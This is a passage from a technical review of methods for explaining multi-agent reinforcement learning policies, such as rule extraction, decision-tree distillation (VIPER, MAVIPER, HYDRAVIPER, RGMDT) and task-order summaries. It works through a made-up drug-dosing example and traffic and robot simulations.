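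Here the highest-ranked argument wins, but a lower-ranked one can win when teammates are involved. Suppose taker 1's model ranks three arguments in this order: taker 2 should mark keeper 3, taker 1 should mark keeper 3, and taker 1 should mark keeper 2. The model accepts the first argument, which rules out the second because both takers would mark the same keeper. No accepted argument conflicts with the third, so taker 1 marks keeper 2. An explainer can trace this choice to the model's prediction that taker 2 will mark keeper 3.

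Kazhdan and colleagues found that, over 1,000 episodes, the extracted models matched the three takers' actions 86%, 68% and 84% of the time. When the models replaced the takers, episodes lasted 10.71 seconds on average, compared with 9.55 seconds for the originals. The takers' task is to get the ball quickly, so the readable models performed worse, taking about 12% longer.

The rankings also suggested that the takers had different roles, which nobody had assigned. For all three, the top-ranked argument was to tackle the ball holder when closest. The next-highest arguments were about marking keepers 2 and 3 for taker 1, only keeper 3 for taker 2, and only keeper 4 for taker 3. However, taker 2's role comes from the model with the lowest fidelity, which gets almost one action in three wrong, and separate scores do not show how often all three models are right at once. Kazhdan and colleagues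 suggest that more arguments could improve taker 2's model. The fixed ranking could also cause some of its errors, since it cannot represent an agent whose priorities change during play.

The researchers also tried the method on Mountain Car, a single-agent task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The extracted model finished episodes in 2.96 milliseconds instead of 55.3, about 18 times faster, because it took less time to compute each action, not because it drove better. It had 1,200 automatically generated arguments, far too many to read, so they showed its behaviour as a picture.

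### Other routes to a readable policy

*Inductive logic programming* searches for general rules that account for specific examples. Veronese and colleagues turned each logged step into an example containing the predicates that were true, the action the agent took and the actions it did not take. The program ILASP then searched for a short set of rules that fit the examples. A person supplies the predicates, the action names and the permitted form of the rules.

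The researchers tested this on two agents that fetch requested shelves in a simulated warehouse. One resulting rule is to turn right when carrying a requested shelf if there is a delivery point to the east. Another is to move forward when carrying a requested shelf if the other agent is visible to the east at any distance. This second rule is easy to read but hard to make sense of.

The rules covered only a small part of what the agents did. The rules' "activation rate", which is how often they imply the action the agent took, rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. Even these figures may overstate how well the rules capture behaviour, because the measure does not penalise rules that also imply other actions. Loading a shelf was the easiest action to capture, probably because no other action has the same effect, whereas an agent can replace a right turn with three left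 turns.

In this test, the predicate for the other agent's position mattered least, and the researchers suggest it could be dropped. This seems to contradict the Overcooked result, but it is weak evidence that the agents ignored each other, because the rules missed most of the agents' actions.

Comparing rule sets may be more useful for finding roles. In a second game, two agents defended a target against a third. The defenders had the same goal, but their rules often implied different actions in the same state. The researchers think each may have learned to cover a different location. The differences between agents' rules also kept changing after the team's score levelled off, so an explainer should extract the rules again after any further training, even if performance looks the same.

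*Evolved policies* can be read directly, without a log of behaviour. Crespi, Custode and Iacca, in *Towards interpretable policies in multi-agent reinforcement learning tasks*, evolved a small decision tree for each of 12 agents in a battle game. A person supplied 34 features, such as "enemy to the left", and a grammar for building conditions from them. Evolution shaped each tree, and reinforcement learning chose the actions at its ends. In seven of ten runs, the team eliminated all its opponents in at least 91% of test episodes, but in the worst run it did so in only 1%. The test was easy because the opponents acted at random. The researchers interpreted one agent's tree as the behaviour of a "wing" that circles above the enemy. They also marked one branch whose rule is effectively random because the agent visited it too rarely to learn a sensible action. Without that mark, a reader could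 mistake the rule for a tactic.

*Concept-based policies* split a neural network in two. One part estimates concepts that people can understand, and the other chooses an action from those estimates alone. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an expert names the concepts and supplies a function that gives their true values during training. The expert can also correct a wrong estimate while the agents are running. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes how comparing two agents' estimates after a collision may show which one misjudged the other's position. Similarly, if dosing agents estimated whether their partner was about to treat, an investigator could check which agent had been wrong before a double dose. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies concepts to how a team's value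 is divided among its agents.

*Sparse equations* are an option when actions are continuous doses. In *Learning sparse symbolic policies for sepsis treatment*, Pettit, Petersen and colleagues (2021) used a simulation of the immune system in sepsis. Every 12 hours, their single policy could use hypothetical drugs to raise or lower the effect of 11 signalling molecules. They first trained a neural network and fixed some of its doses at the maximum or minimum where this barely reduced performance. They then used a search program to look for equations that could set the remaining doses. Finally, they set doses to zero wherever doing so reduced performance by less than 5%. A person supplied the simulator, the mathematical symbols and the acceptable loss of performance.

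The final policy never uses six of the drugs, gives three at a constant dose, and sets two by equation:

$$a_{\text{TNF}} = \sin(\text{IL8}) - \sin(\text{sIL1r}), \qquad a_{\text{IL8}} = \cos(\text{IL8} - \text{IL1})$$

The names stand for signalling molecules. A positive dose strengthens a molecule's effect and a negative one weakens it.

Simplifying the policy greatly increased mortality among simulated patients, from 10.3% with the neural network to 29.0% with the final policy. Without treatment, mortality was 55.7%. Most of the increase came from fixing doses at their limits, which raised mortality to 37.0% before later steps reduced it. The researchers tested the drugs one at a time, so they may have missed losses in performance that appear only when several doses are fixed together.

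They interpret the IL8 equation as a response to dangerously spreading inflammation, with the policy reducing its support for IL8 as the gap between IL8 and IL1 grows. But over the range they discuss, from 0 to about 0.5, the dose falls only from 1 to 0.88, so the policy gives nearly the full dose throughout, which is easy to miss when reading the equation.

These methods leave different decisions to people:

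| Method | A person supplies | The computer works out |
|---|---|---|
| Policy graph | Predicates and a measure of similarity between states | How often each action and transition occurs |
| MARLeME | Candidate rules, conflicts, default order and threshold | Which rules take priority |
| Inductive logic programming | Predicates, action names and permitted rule forms | The rules |
| Evolved policies | Features and a grammar | The trees and their actions |
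| Named concepts | Concepts and their true values in training | How to estimate the concepts and act on them |
| Sparse equations | Simulator, symbols and acceptable loss | Which drugs to use and how to set the doses |

### Letting a program choose the vocabulary

In every row of the table, a person limits what the explanation can contain. If nobody defines a predicate for the partner's dose, no amount of data will produce a rule about it. Critics can reasonably object that a hand-written vocabulary partly determines the explanation in advance.

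One reply is to let an algorithm choose from a long list of candidates. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, keep a concept if losing it would make the agent confuse states that call for different actions. They measure this confusion by comparing action values in states that share the same concepts:

$$\epsilon = \max_{s,\,s' \text{ with the same concepts}} \; \max_a \, |Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)|$$

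In the earlier dosing table, survival with high fluids is 70 without a vasopressor and 20 with one. If the fluid agent's vocabulary covers only blood pressure, it cannot distinguish these two situations, and ε is at least 50. Adding a predicate for the vasopressor separates them, so the algorithm is likely to select it.

Raman and colleagues also prove that a policy using the chosen concepts loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in value compared with the best policy. This guarantee is weak in practice because with γ = 0.99 the limit is 20,000ε, so if survival is worth 100, the guarantee is useless unless ε is below 0.005. In experiments on standard benchmarks and in healthcare environments, however, the algorithm recovered sets of concepts that people had selected by hand and performed as well or better, although someone still has to write the list of candidate concepts.

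A language model could write the list of predicates. However, *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) warns that methods relying on the model alone are sensitive to the wording of the prompt and may leave out predicates in unfamiliar tasks. The paper introduces *UniPred*, a robot-planning system that combines a model's suggestions with feedback from the task. Decision trees can also produce predicates from the data, but Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues point out that these predicates may themselves need explaining. A tree might separate "sugar high" from "sugar low" at a threshold that means nothing to a clinician.

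A more radical reply is to let the agents learn their own concepts. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, gave agents in a combat game 16 unlabelled concept slots and trained them to play using only what the slots contained. The researchers named each slot after the part of the observation it influenced most, such as "enemy 3" or "teammate 1", then switched slots off one at a time. Losing the "enemy 3" slot cut the win rate from 100% to zero, while losing either teammate slot cut it to 90%. Each test had only ten episodes, so the drop to 90% is a difference of one game.

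These tests show that some slots strongly affect play, but their names are less certain. The naming procedure matched each of 11 parts of the observation to a different slot, even if the match was poor, and left five slots unnamed. People also had to choose the number of slots, and eight were too few for harder battles.

*Prism* (2026) shows the same gap between a concept's effect and its meaning in a single agent that plays the board game Go. Replacing the moves linked to one discovered concept with random ones cut the agent's win rate from 100% to 51.8%, although the concept was active in only 15.4% of positions. The researchers could identify the concept as important, but they had only a label for it, "C16", and no description of what it meant.

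A clinician would therefore still need to work out what a concept discovered in a dosing team means. An easier check is to extract the rules several times with different vocabularies, as Domenech i Vila and colleagues did. If adding the partner's dose makes the rules much better at predicting the fluid agent's choices in new runs, the rules built from the shorter vocabulary missed part of how the agents coordinate.

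## Extracting decision trees that still coordinate

A decision tree is a readable policy that can also run in place of the agent it describes. Each branching point, or node, tests a feature of the observation, and each path ends at a leaf, which gives an action. A small tree for the fluid agent might first test whether blood pressure is below 65. If it isn't, the action is no fluids. If it is, the tree tests whether a vasopressor is running, and the action is low fluids if one is and high fluids if not. This tree has three leaves and a depth of two, which is the largest number of tests on any path.

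MARLeME needs a person to write the candidate rules, but tree extraction needs only a list of features. A standard fitting procedure then picks the tests and thresholds that best separate the expert policy's actions. It is harder to keep a team coordinated once trees replace its networks. The evidence on this comes from games and simulators, including simulated traffic in two German cities, and none of it involves patients.

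### Learning from the tree's own mistakes

The obvious way to extract a tree is to record the expert policy and fit a tree to its choices. But a small tree will sometimes choose differently from the expert, which can lead to states the expert never reached, so the tree has no examples of them. Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025), in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, fitted trees in this way to networks that control seven sets of traffic lights in a simulation of Ingolstadt. The average queue length was 169 with the trees and 23 with the networks.

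Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, dealt with this problem in a method called VIPER. They designed it for a single agent, and wanted trees simple enough to prove things about. Each round has five steps:

1. Run the latest tree and record the states it reaches. In the first round, run the expert instead.
2. Label every recorded state with the action the expert would take there.
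3. Add these examples to those from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from all the examples, picking states with a high weight more often.
5. Fit a new tree to this training set.

After the last round, VIPER tests the trees and keeps the best one. The weight of a state is the gap between the expert's value and the value of the worst available action:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Suppose for now that one network sets both doses. In the earlier example of low blood pressure, survival was 40% with neither drug, 70% with either drug alone and 20% with both. If the expert gives only fluids, V is 70 and the worst joint dose has a value of 20, so the weight is 70 − 20 = 50. For a patient with normal blood pressure, suppose survival is 90% with neither drug, 89% with fluids, 88% with a vasopressor and 85% with both. The expert gives neither, so the weight is 90 − 85 = 5.

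If the log contains 900 normal states and 100 low ones, the low states make up 10% of the log but about 53% of the training set. A small tree will therefore use most of its leaves for patients whose dose matters.

Bastani and colleagues prove a result that explains why this should help. Ignoring discounting, the return lost by replacing the expert with a tree is:

$$\text{lost return} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(V(s_t) - Q(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

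V and Q are the expert's, but they are evaluated on the states and actions from the tree's own runs. A tree that withholds fluids once when blood pressure is low, and otherwise matches the expert, loses 70 − 40 = 30 points. Measured by fidelity, this is one mismatch, the same as a harmless one. In an example the researchers constructed, a policy that differs from the expert in a single state earns nothing, while one that differs almost everywhere earns nearly the full reward.

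They also prove that the weighting limits how quickly the lost return can grow with the length of a run, but the proof requires a type of error measure that tree fitting doesn't have. The proof therefore motivates VIPER but doesn't guarantee anything about the trees it produces.

In Pong, VIPER achieved a perfect score with a tree of 769 nodes, while DAGGER, an older version of the loop without the weights, needed 7,967. Tree size also depended heavily on the task. Three nodes were enough to balance a pole on a cart, but the tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and still scored slightly below the network it imitated.

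The benefit of the weights is disputed. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that on the original Atari version of Pong, trees of the same size did about equally well with and without the weights. Poor estimates of the expert's values or differences in how the two studies built their trees could explain this. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) accepts that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAGGER's but argues that even better trade-offs between size and performance are possible. According to *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), a more basic limit is that the extracted policy will perform poorly if a tree cannot approximate the expert well.

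The first step of the loop is a problem in medicine because researchers can't use an unfinished tree to treat patients just to find out which states it reaches. Without a patient simulator, they can only label past records with the expert's doses, which is close to the simple imitation that failed in Ingolstadt.

Computing the weights also requires the expert's Q-values. For a team, these usually come from the central critic, which the developer may not supply. VIPER can instead use the logarithm of the probability a network gives each action, but one agent's probabilities don't show the value of a joint dose.

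### From one tree to a team

Milani and colleagues extended VIPER to teams in two ways. Their simpler method, IVIPER, runs VIPER separately for each agent. While it builds the fluid tree, the neural network still chooses the vasopressor dose, and while it builds the vasopressor tree, the neural network still chooses the fluid dose. Each tree therefore learns alongside an expert neural network, even though its partner will be another tree once trees replace the whole team.

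This can hide serious mistakes. Suppose the fluid tree sometimes withholds fluids from a patient who needs them. The neural vasopressor agent might raise the dose as blood pressure falls, so the patient recovers and the fluid tree looks fine. A vasopressor tree with only a few tests might not do this, and the patient would then get neither drug.

Their other method, MAVIPER, builds the trees together. It runs all the trees as a team to collect data, then grows them in turn, one level at a time. Before adding a test, it predicts what each agent's finished tree would do in every example. It drops an example if too few of these predictions match the experts' actions, because one agent's correct choice may be worth little if its partners choose wrongly.

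Milani and colleagues set the threshold at one less than the number of agents, so in a team of three, at least two trees must be right for MAVIPER to keep an example. With two dosing agents, it would drop only the examples that both trees get wrong. Dropping these could be risky in medicine, because the patients whose treatment is hardest to capture in a small tree may also be the ones who most need the right dose.

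HYDRAVIPER, the method that Chen, Milani and colleagues developed, fits the trees separately but gives every agent the same weighted examples. The weight depends on the team's value, which is the average of its agents' values:

$$w_{\text{team}}(s) = V_{\text{team}}(s) - \min_{a_1,\dots,a_N} Q_{\text{team}}(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)$$

The minimum covers every joint action, so the weight measures how much the team could lose if all its agents chose badly at once. IVIPER's weight measures only the harm that one agent could do while its partners take their expert actions. MAVIPER's weight compares the agent's expert action with its worst action, averaged over what its partners might do.

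The difference is clearest in a state where neither agent can do much harm alone. The table below adds a borderline blood pressure to the two earlier states. The survival figures are made up, and for MAVIPER each partner dose is equally likely. When blood pressure is low, the experts give fluids and nothing else. Otherwise, they give nothing.

| Blood pressure | Survival with neither / fluids / vasopressor / both | IVIPER weight (fluid agent, vasopressor agent) | MAVIPER weight (same order) | HYDRAVIPER weight (both) |
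|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90 / 89 / 88 / 85 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 5 |
| Borderline | 80 / 78 / 78 / 30 | 2, 2 | 25, 25 | 50 |
| Low | 40 / 70 / 70 / 20 | 30, 50 | 15, 25 | 50 |

IVIPER gives the borderline state about as little weight as the normal state, because a single wrong dose there lowers survival by only 2 points. But if both trees wrongly treat the patient, survival drops from 80% to 30%. HYDRAVIPER gives the borderline state as much weight as the low blood pressure state.

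HYDRAVIPER also saves simulation time. In each round, it discards examples whose weight is close to zero and collects roughly enough new ones to replace them, instead of collecting the same amount of data every time. This leaves more of the budget for later rounds, when the trees are closer to their final form.

To choose among the teams of trees from different rounds, it uses a bandit algorithm, a method for dividing a limited number of trials among uncertain options. After some initial tests of every team, the next test goes to the team with the highest score:

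$$\text{average return so far} + \sqrt{\frac{c \ln B}{n}}$$

Here n is the number of tests the team has had, B is the total number of tests allowed, and c controls how much extra credit a team gets for having few tests. Suppose B is 1,000, c is 4 and the return is minus the queue length. Team X has averaged a queue of 20 over 50 tests, and team Y has averaged 20.5 over 14. The extra credit is 0.74 for X and 1.40 for Y, so their scores are −19.26 and −19.10. Team Y gets the next test because its average is less certain and could turn out better.

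### How well the trees work together

Milani and colleagues measure trees in two ways. The individual performance ratio replaces one agent with its tree and leaves its partners as neural networks. The joint performance ratio replaces the whole team:

$$\text{individual} = \frac{U(\text{tree } i, \text{ expert partners})}{U(\text{all experts})}, \qquad \text{joint} = \frac{U(\text{all trees})}{U(\text{all experts})}$$

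U is the team's performance, such as its success rate, and any opponents keep their expert policies. A ratio of 1 means the team performs as well as it does with the experts. Suppose a team of two neural dosing policies saves 80 of 100 simulated patients. With either policy replaced by its tree, the team saves 76, and with both replaced, it saves 48. The individual ratios are then both 0.95, and the joint ratio is 0.60.

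Milani and colleagues trained neural experts with MADDPG, a method that gives each agent a central critic during training, and extracted trees up to six levels deep. In one simulated game, two defenders have to cover two targets while an adversary tries to identify the real one. With trees of depth six, the individual ratios for defenders were above 0.75 under both IVIPER and MAVIPER. But with trees of depth four, pairs of IVIPER defenders succeeded in only 32% of episodes against the expert adversary, compared with 76% for MAVIPER and 90% for the neural defenders. The joint ratios, relative to the neural defenders, were about 0.36 for IVIPER and 0.84 for MAVIPER.

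The trees suggested a reason. The two MAVIPER defenders each relied mostly on information about a different target, effectively dividing the work. Both IVIPER defenders relied mostly on information about the real target, which left the other target uncovered and could also show the adversary which target was real. Anyone explaining a team's policies can check for the same pattern by comparing which features each agent's tree uses most.

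In a chase between predators and prey, MAVIPER clearly beat IVIPER in only two of the settings tested. At depth six, MAVIPER, IVIPER and simple imitation performed about equally when the researchers scored the defenders by reward instead of success, because the reward also depends on how well the adversary plays. For dosing agents, survival would probably be a better basis for these ratios than a training reward that mixes in other signals.

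Chen, Milani and colleagues compared all three methods on trees with a maximum depth of four. Cooperative navigation is a game in which three agents have to cover three targets without colliding. In the traffic tests, each agent controls the lights at one junction, and the simulations reproduce rush-hour traffic at three junctions in Cologne and seven in Ingolstadt. Lower figures are better throughout:

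| | Neural experts | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation, penalty | 122.7 | 160.9 | 144.4 | 144.5 |
| Time to extract trees (seconds) | – | 2,445 | 21,189 | 206 |
| Cologne, queue length | 18.9 | 22.1 | 25.9 | 16.7 |
| Time to extract trees (seconds) | – | 33,841 | 37,504 | 13,652 |
| Ingolstadt, queue length | 23.0 | 21.5 | 24.3 | 19.8 |
| Time to extract trees (seconds) | – | 75,710 | 52,317 | 11,204 |

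In cooperative navigation, HYDRAVIPER performed as well as MAVIPER and was about a hundred times faster, but all the trees did worse than the neural experts. In traffic, HYDRAVIPER's trees had shorter average queues than the experts they imitated. This improvement is fairly convincing in Ingolstadt, where the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, but could be due to chance in Cologne, where they do. With a tenth of the simulated runs, HYDRAVIPER still had average queues of 18.8 and 21.9.

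MAVIPER was the only method that grew its trees together, yet it had the longest average queues in both cities, so joint fitting does not guarantee good coordination. The shared weights probably matter more, since HYDRAVIPER did worse in both cooperative navigation and Cologne when it used IVIPER's weights instead.

Anyone using HYDRAVIPER's trees to explain the original traffic controllers would still have to measure the trees' fidelity, because a tree can shorten queues without behaving like the controller it is meant to explain.

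### A bound on the lost return

MAVIPER comes with no guarantee about how much return its trees might lose. Chen, Mei and colleagues (2024) tried to provide one in *RGMDT*. Their method starts from the fact that a tree gives the same action for every observation that reaches the same leaf. Little return is lost if those observations have similar action values.

RGMDT represents each observation by a list of action values and compares lists by cosine distance, which measures how far two lists point in different directions and is 0 when one is a multiple of the other. Suppose no fluids and high fluids are worth 40 and 70 in one state and 20 and 35 in another. The distance is 0 and high fluids is the better choice in both states, so they can safely share a leaf. If the values in the second state were 70 and 20 instead, the distance would be about 0.28, and sharing a leaf would force a bad choice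 in one of the states. The full method also includes what the partners might observe and do.

The method groups observations with similar values, then grows a tree to separate the groups. With several agents, it adds one level to each tree in turn and recalculates the values to account for the other trees so far. Chen, Mei and colleagues give this bound:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\text{trees}) \le O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{\log_2(L+1)-1}}\; n\, Q_{\max}\right)$$

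J is the average return, π* is the expert policy, L is the maximum number of leaves in each tree, and n is the number of agents. ε is the average cosine distance between observations and the centre of their group, and Q_max is the length of the largest list of values. The bound is tighter when the observations at each leaf are more alike, and looser with more agents.

The O in the bound hides a constant that the researchers do not state, so nobody can use the formula to calculate the most survival that a given pair of dosing trees could lose. The effect of tree size is also unclear because the theorem divides ε by the logarithm, but the researchers multiply by it when they discuss their results. More leaves should still help by making the observations at each leaf more alike.

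In experiments on a maze task with two agents, RGMDT succeeded with only two leaves per tree, while every other tree method in the comparison, including MAVIPER, failed. With three agents and four leaves per tree, again only RGMDT succeeded. This success depended on coordination. When the researchers did not grow the trees in turn, the average reward fell from 42 to 16 and the team failed its task.

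These tiny trees are harder to read than their size suggests, because each test compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. A clinician can easily judge "blood pressure below 65", but not "0.6 × blood pressure − 0.3 × heart rate + 2 × lactate below 20". When the researchers switched to tests on one feature at a time, the reward fell to 26 and the team of agents failed.

### Choosing a method and a size

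IVIPER is a reasonable choice when only one agent needs a tree, or when the agents don't have to coordinate. This may be true of the landmark-finding agents that search a scan without communicating. For agents that depend on each other, HYDRAVIPER has the best evidence so far, but using it requires a simulator and access to the central critic. RGMDT may suit a team that needs extremely small trees and whose readers can work with weighted sums.

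Anyone extracting trees should test them both separately and together, whichever method they use. High individual ratios with a low joint ratio mean that the trees rely on neural partners. Deeper trees may not fix this, so it is better to check first whether the trees were fitted with expert partners and whether their features include what the partner is doing.

HYDRAVIPER slows down as teams grow, because computing its weights requires a search through every joint action. The seven junctions in Ingolstadt have 1,944 joint actions. Chen, Milani and colleagues split them into two groups of neighbouring junctions, which reduced the number to 72 for the larger group and cut the running time by 20% without hurting performance. Random groups did worse. Grouping assumes that distant agents have little effect on each other, which is plausible for traffic but much less so for drugs in a patient.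 Six drugs with five dose levels each would have 15,625 joint doses, and separating heart drugs from kidney drugs could hide a dangerous interaction.

Finding the right tree depth requires testing several. In HYDRAVIPER's experiments, a depth of four worked better than two or three, and slightly better than five. The researchers suspect they had too little data to coordinate the deeper trees.

Another option is to prune a large tree. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, removed branches from single-agent trees and reran the policy after each change. Performance usually held up until the tree shrank to a certain size, then dropped sharply. But in a simulated moon landing, the average score fell from 237 with 1,024 leaves to 138 with 116, then recovered to 206 with 32. Scores varied widely between runs, so part of this may be noise,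 but someone who stopped at the first big drop would have missed a much smaller and apparently better tree. With a team, each pruned tree should run alongside the other agents' trees, since a branch that looks useless with expert partners may be needed without them.

Some trees match their experts closely but are far too large to read. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, extracted trees from teams of simulated drones that send each other messages. For teams of five, fidelity rose with depth, but so did size:

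| Maximum depth | Fidelity | Internal nodes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.2% | not given |
| 12 | 95.4% | not given |
| 15 | 97.9% | about 1,800 |
| 20 | 98.3% | about 4,200 |

Going from depth 15 to 20 more than doubled the size of each tree for a gain of 0.4 points. Better features helped much more. At depth 15, fidelity was 78.2% with the drones' raw observations and 97.9% when Farooq and Iqbal added features such as distances to other drones and the messages received. When a tree has low fidelity, it therefore makes sense to try improving the features before allowing more depth.

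About 68% of the remaining disagreements with the networks occurred when a drone had at least three others within communication range, so the trees were least reliable where teamwork was probably most complicated. To make the trees usable for auditing, Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting smaller parts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to possible collisions. A dosing team's explainer could similarly extract the branches that lead to high doses of both drugs, but a reader would then see only the kinds of danger chosen in advance.

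A tree's small size does not prove that people understand it. Chen, Milani and colleagues measured performance and computing requirements, not human understanding, and Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that the number of leaves is only a proxy for readability. A tree of depth four has at most 16 leaves and fits easily on a page, but to predict a joint dose, a clinician would have to follow two such trees at once and notice when the combined doses are dangerous.

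## Summarising teamwork and answering questions about it

An explanation can describe who on the team did which task, with whom and in what order, rather than each agent's rules. People who work with a learned agent seem to want this. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) tested an agent that announced what it was trying to do. The announcements helped people adapt to the agent, but participants also wanted it to notice their mistakes and negotiate who did what.

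Saulières describes a precedent for single agents, a method that summarises a policy as landmarks the agent tries to reach, some in a fixed order and others in any order. Kayla Boggess, Sarit Kraus and Lu Feng have done much of the work on teams. The evidence comes from simulated robots and video games, and volunteers, rather than clinicians treating patients, tested the explanations.

### The most likely run of a central controller

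Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, started with teams that follow a single joint policy. In their example, a drone and two ground robots must rescue a victim, remove an obstacle and fight a fire. Rescuing the victim takes the drone and one ground robot, removing the obstacle takes both ground robots, and any robot can fight the fire.

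The method logs the trained team and describes each robot's state with six predicates, such as "has detected the victim". It then builds something like a policy graph for the whole team. Even this small example has 63 states and 577 transitions, so the method picks out the most probable path from start to finish. The probability of a path is the product of its step probabilities. Giving each step a length of −log p turns this into a search for the shortest route:

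$$\text{most probable path} = \arg\max \prod_t p_t = \arg\min \sum_t -\log p_t$$

The final chart keeps only the steps at which a robot completes a task:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drone** | Victim | – | Fire |
| **Ground robot 1** | – | Obstacle | – |
| **Ground robot 2** | Victim | Obstacle | – |

Even the most probable path can be unlikely. This one has seven steps, and if each had a probability of 80%, the team would follow the whole path in only 21% of runs. A chart like this should therefore include the path's probability.

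The method also answers questions such as "When does the drone rescue the victim?" It separates the states in which the drone does this from those in which it doesn't, then looks for the shortest combination of predicates that distinguishes them. Without further help, the method answered that the drone rescues the victim when it detects the victim and ground robot 1 does not detect the fire, or when it detects the victim and ground robot 1 does not detect the obstacle. This answer omits the second robot that every rescue needs.

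To fix this, the researchers restricted the search to relevant robots, predicates and actions. With four robots, the unrestricted search failed to finish within an hour, while the restricted one took 31 milliseconds. But a person has to specify what is relevant, including which tasks need several robots, so the answer partly repeats what that person already knew. The filter could also leave out the condition that matters, just as a badly chosen set of predicates could.

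In a study of 116 people, participants answered on average 1.8 of 2 questions correctly with the charts and 0.9 with animations of the same path. However, they rated the charts significantly higher than the animations on only one of seven measures, completeness. With the filtered answers, they got on average 5.2 of 6 questions right, compared with 2.3 with the unfiltered ones.

### Asking whether the team could do something else

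A user who sees a plan may wonder why the team does not work in another order. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, let users ask about a sequence, such as "Why don't robots 1 and 2 remove the obstacle before robot 2 fights the fire alone?" The method translates it into a logical formula:

$$P_{>0}\big[\Diamond(\text{obstacle}_{1,2} \land \Diamond\, \text{fire}_{2})\big]$$

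The symbol ◇ means "eventually". The formula is true if there is some chance that robots 1 and 2 remove the obstacle and that robot 2 later fights the fire. Model checking here means exhaustively searching the map of logged behaviour for a path that satisfies the formula.

If the user's sequence is not in the map, the method runs the team again from states where the sequence was going well and data were scarce, and adds the new behaviour to the map. If the sequence still never occurs, the method looks for the first task that fails. It compares states where the team completed that task with states where it did not, explains the difference, corrects the user's sequence and repeats until the whole sequence works. In one answer, the method gave two reasons why a sequence failed: the robots had to fight the fire before removing the obstacle, and robot 1 needed robot 3's help to rescue the victim.

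How reliable a "no" from this method is depends on how much behaviour it has sampled. The researchers used ten extra runs of up to 50 steps. If a sequence would occur in 5% of such runs, all ten would miss it about 60% of the time. The proof that a "yes" is always right also has a gap. The map treats two situations as the same if the robots have completed the same tasks, so it can join the beginning of one run to the end of another, creating a sequence the team might never perform.

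The word "must" also needs care. The method reports that the robots had to fight the fire first because they had already fought it in every logged case where they removed the obstacle. The log would look the same whether the fire blocked the way or the robots had merely learned to start with it, so only an experiment can tell which is true. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) suggests one way to do this, using a system for autonomous driving that combines a language model with simulations of what would have happened otherwise. The system improved the perceived correctness of explanations by at least 7.7% over the alternatives tested.

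In the 2023 study, 88 participants saw an explanation of why one plan failed and judged whether another would work. They answered an average of 3.1 of 4 questions correctly with the study's method and 0.6 with a method adapted from single-agent research. The adapted method explained only the first failure, while half the questions involved plans with several, so the design of the comparison accounts for some of the difference. Still, 0.6 is well below the average of 2 expected from random yes-or-no answers, so the partial explanations probably misled people or left them unsure. Yet participants did not rate them significantly less complete than the study's explanations, perhaps because they could not tell how many failures an explanation had left out.

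### Building a task order from separate logs

When agents act separately, there may be no joint log to search. In their paper on decentralised policies, Boggess and colleagues link the agents' logs through shared tasks. They assume that agents who share a task complete it at the same moment, so the task can serve as a common reference point.

Suppose three robots leave these logs after one run (the example is made up):

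| Robot | Tasks in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | Fire, obstacle, victim |
| 2 | Fire, victim |
| 3 | Obstacle, stairs |

The algorithm works through them as follows:

1. It reads robot 1's log and draws start → fire → obstacle → victim.
2. It reads robot 2's log. The fire and the victim are already in the diagram, so it adds robot 2's name to both and draws an arrow from fire to victim.
3. It reads robot 3's log, adds robot 3's name to the obstacle, and draws start → obstacle → stairs.
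4. It deletes every arrow that a longer route makes unnecessary. The arrow from fire to victim goes, because the route through the obstacle already puts them in that order. So does the arrow from start to obstacle.

The result is a Hasse diagram, a drawing of a partial order with no redundant arrows:

$$\text{start} \to \text{fire}_{1,2} \to \text{obstacle}_{1,3} \to \begin{cases} \text{victim}_{1,2} \\ \text{stairs}_{3} \end{cases}$$

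Robot 3's log does not include the fire, but the diagram shows that the fire came before anything robot 3 did. It also shows that nobody can tell from these logs whether robot 3 checked the stairs before or after the rescue.

Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram is *correct*, meaning that no route through it puts an agent's tasks in the wrong order, and *complete*, meaning that each agent's full sequence appears along at least one route. The theorem covers only the episode that produced the logs, not what the agents will do next time or why they worked in that order. The researchers suggest showing the most frequent diagram as a guide to future behaviour, but in the largest search-and-rescue test, 100 episodes gave 100 different diagrams, so none was more frequent than the others.

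### When, why not and what next

To answer questions about the team in general, the method combines diagrams from many simulated runs. In a second run, there is no fire, robots 1 and 3 again remove the obstacle, robots 1 and 2 rescue the victim, and robot 3 checks the stairs. If a user asks "When do robots 1 and 2 rescue the victim?", the method lists the conditions that held at each rescue. If a diagram doesn't specify whether a task came before or after the rescue, the method counts the task as done but marks it as uncertain, to avoid overlooking something the rescue might depend on.

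| | Robots 1 and 2 take part (R) | Fire out (F) | Obstacle gone (O) | Stairs checked (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Uncertain, counted as yes |
| **Run 2** | Yes | No | Yes | Uncertain, counted as yes |

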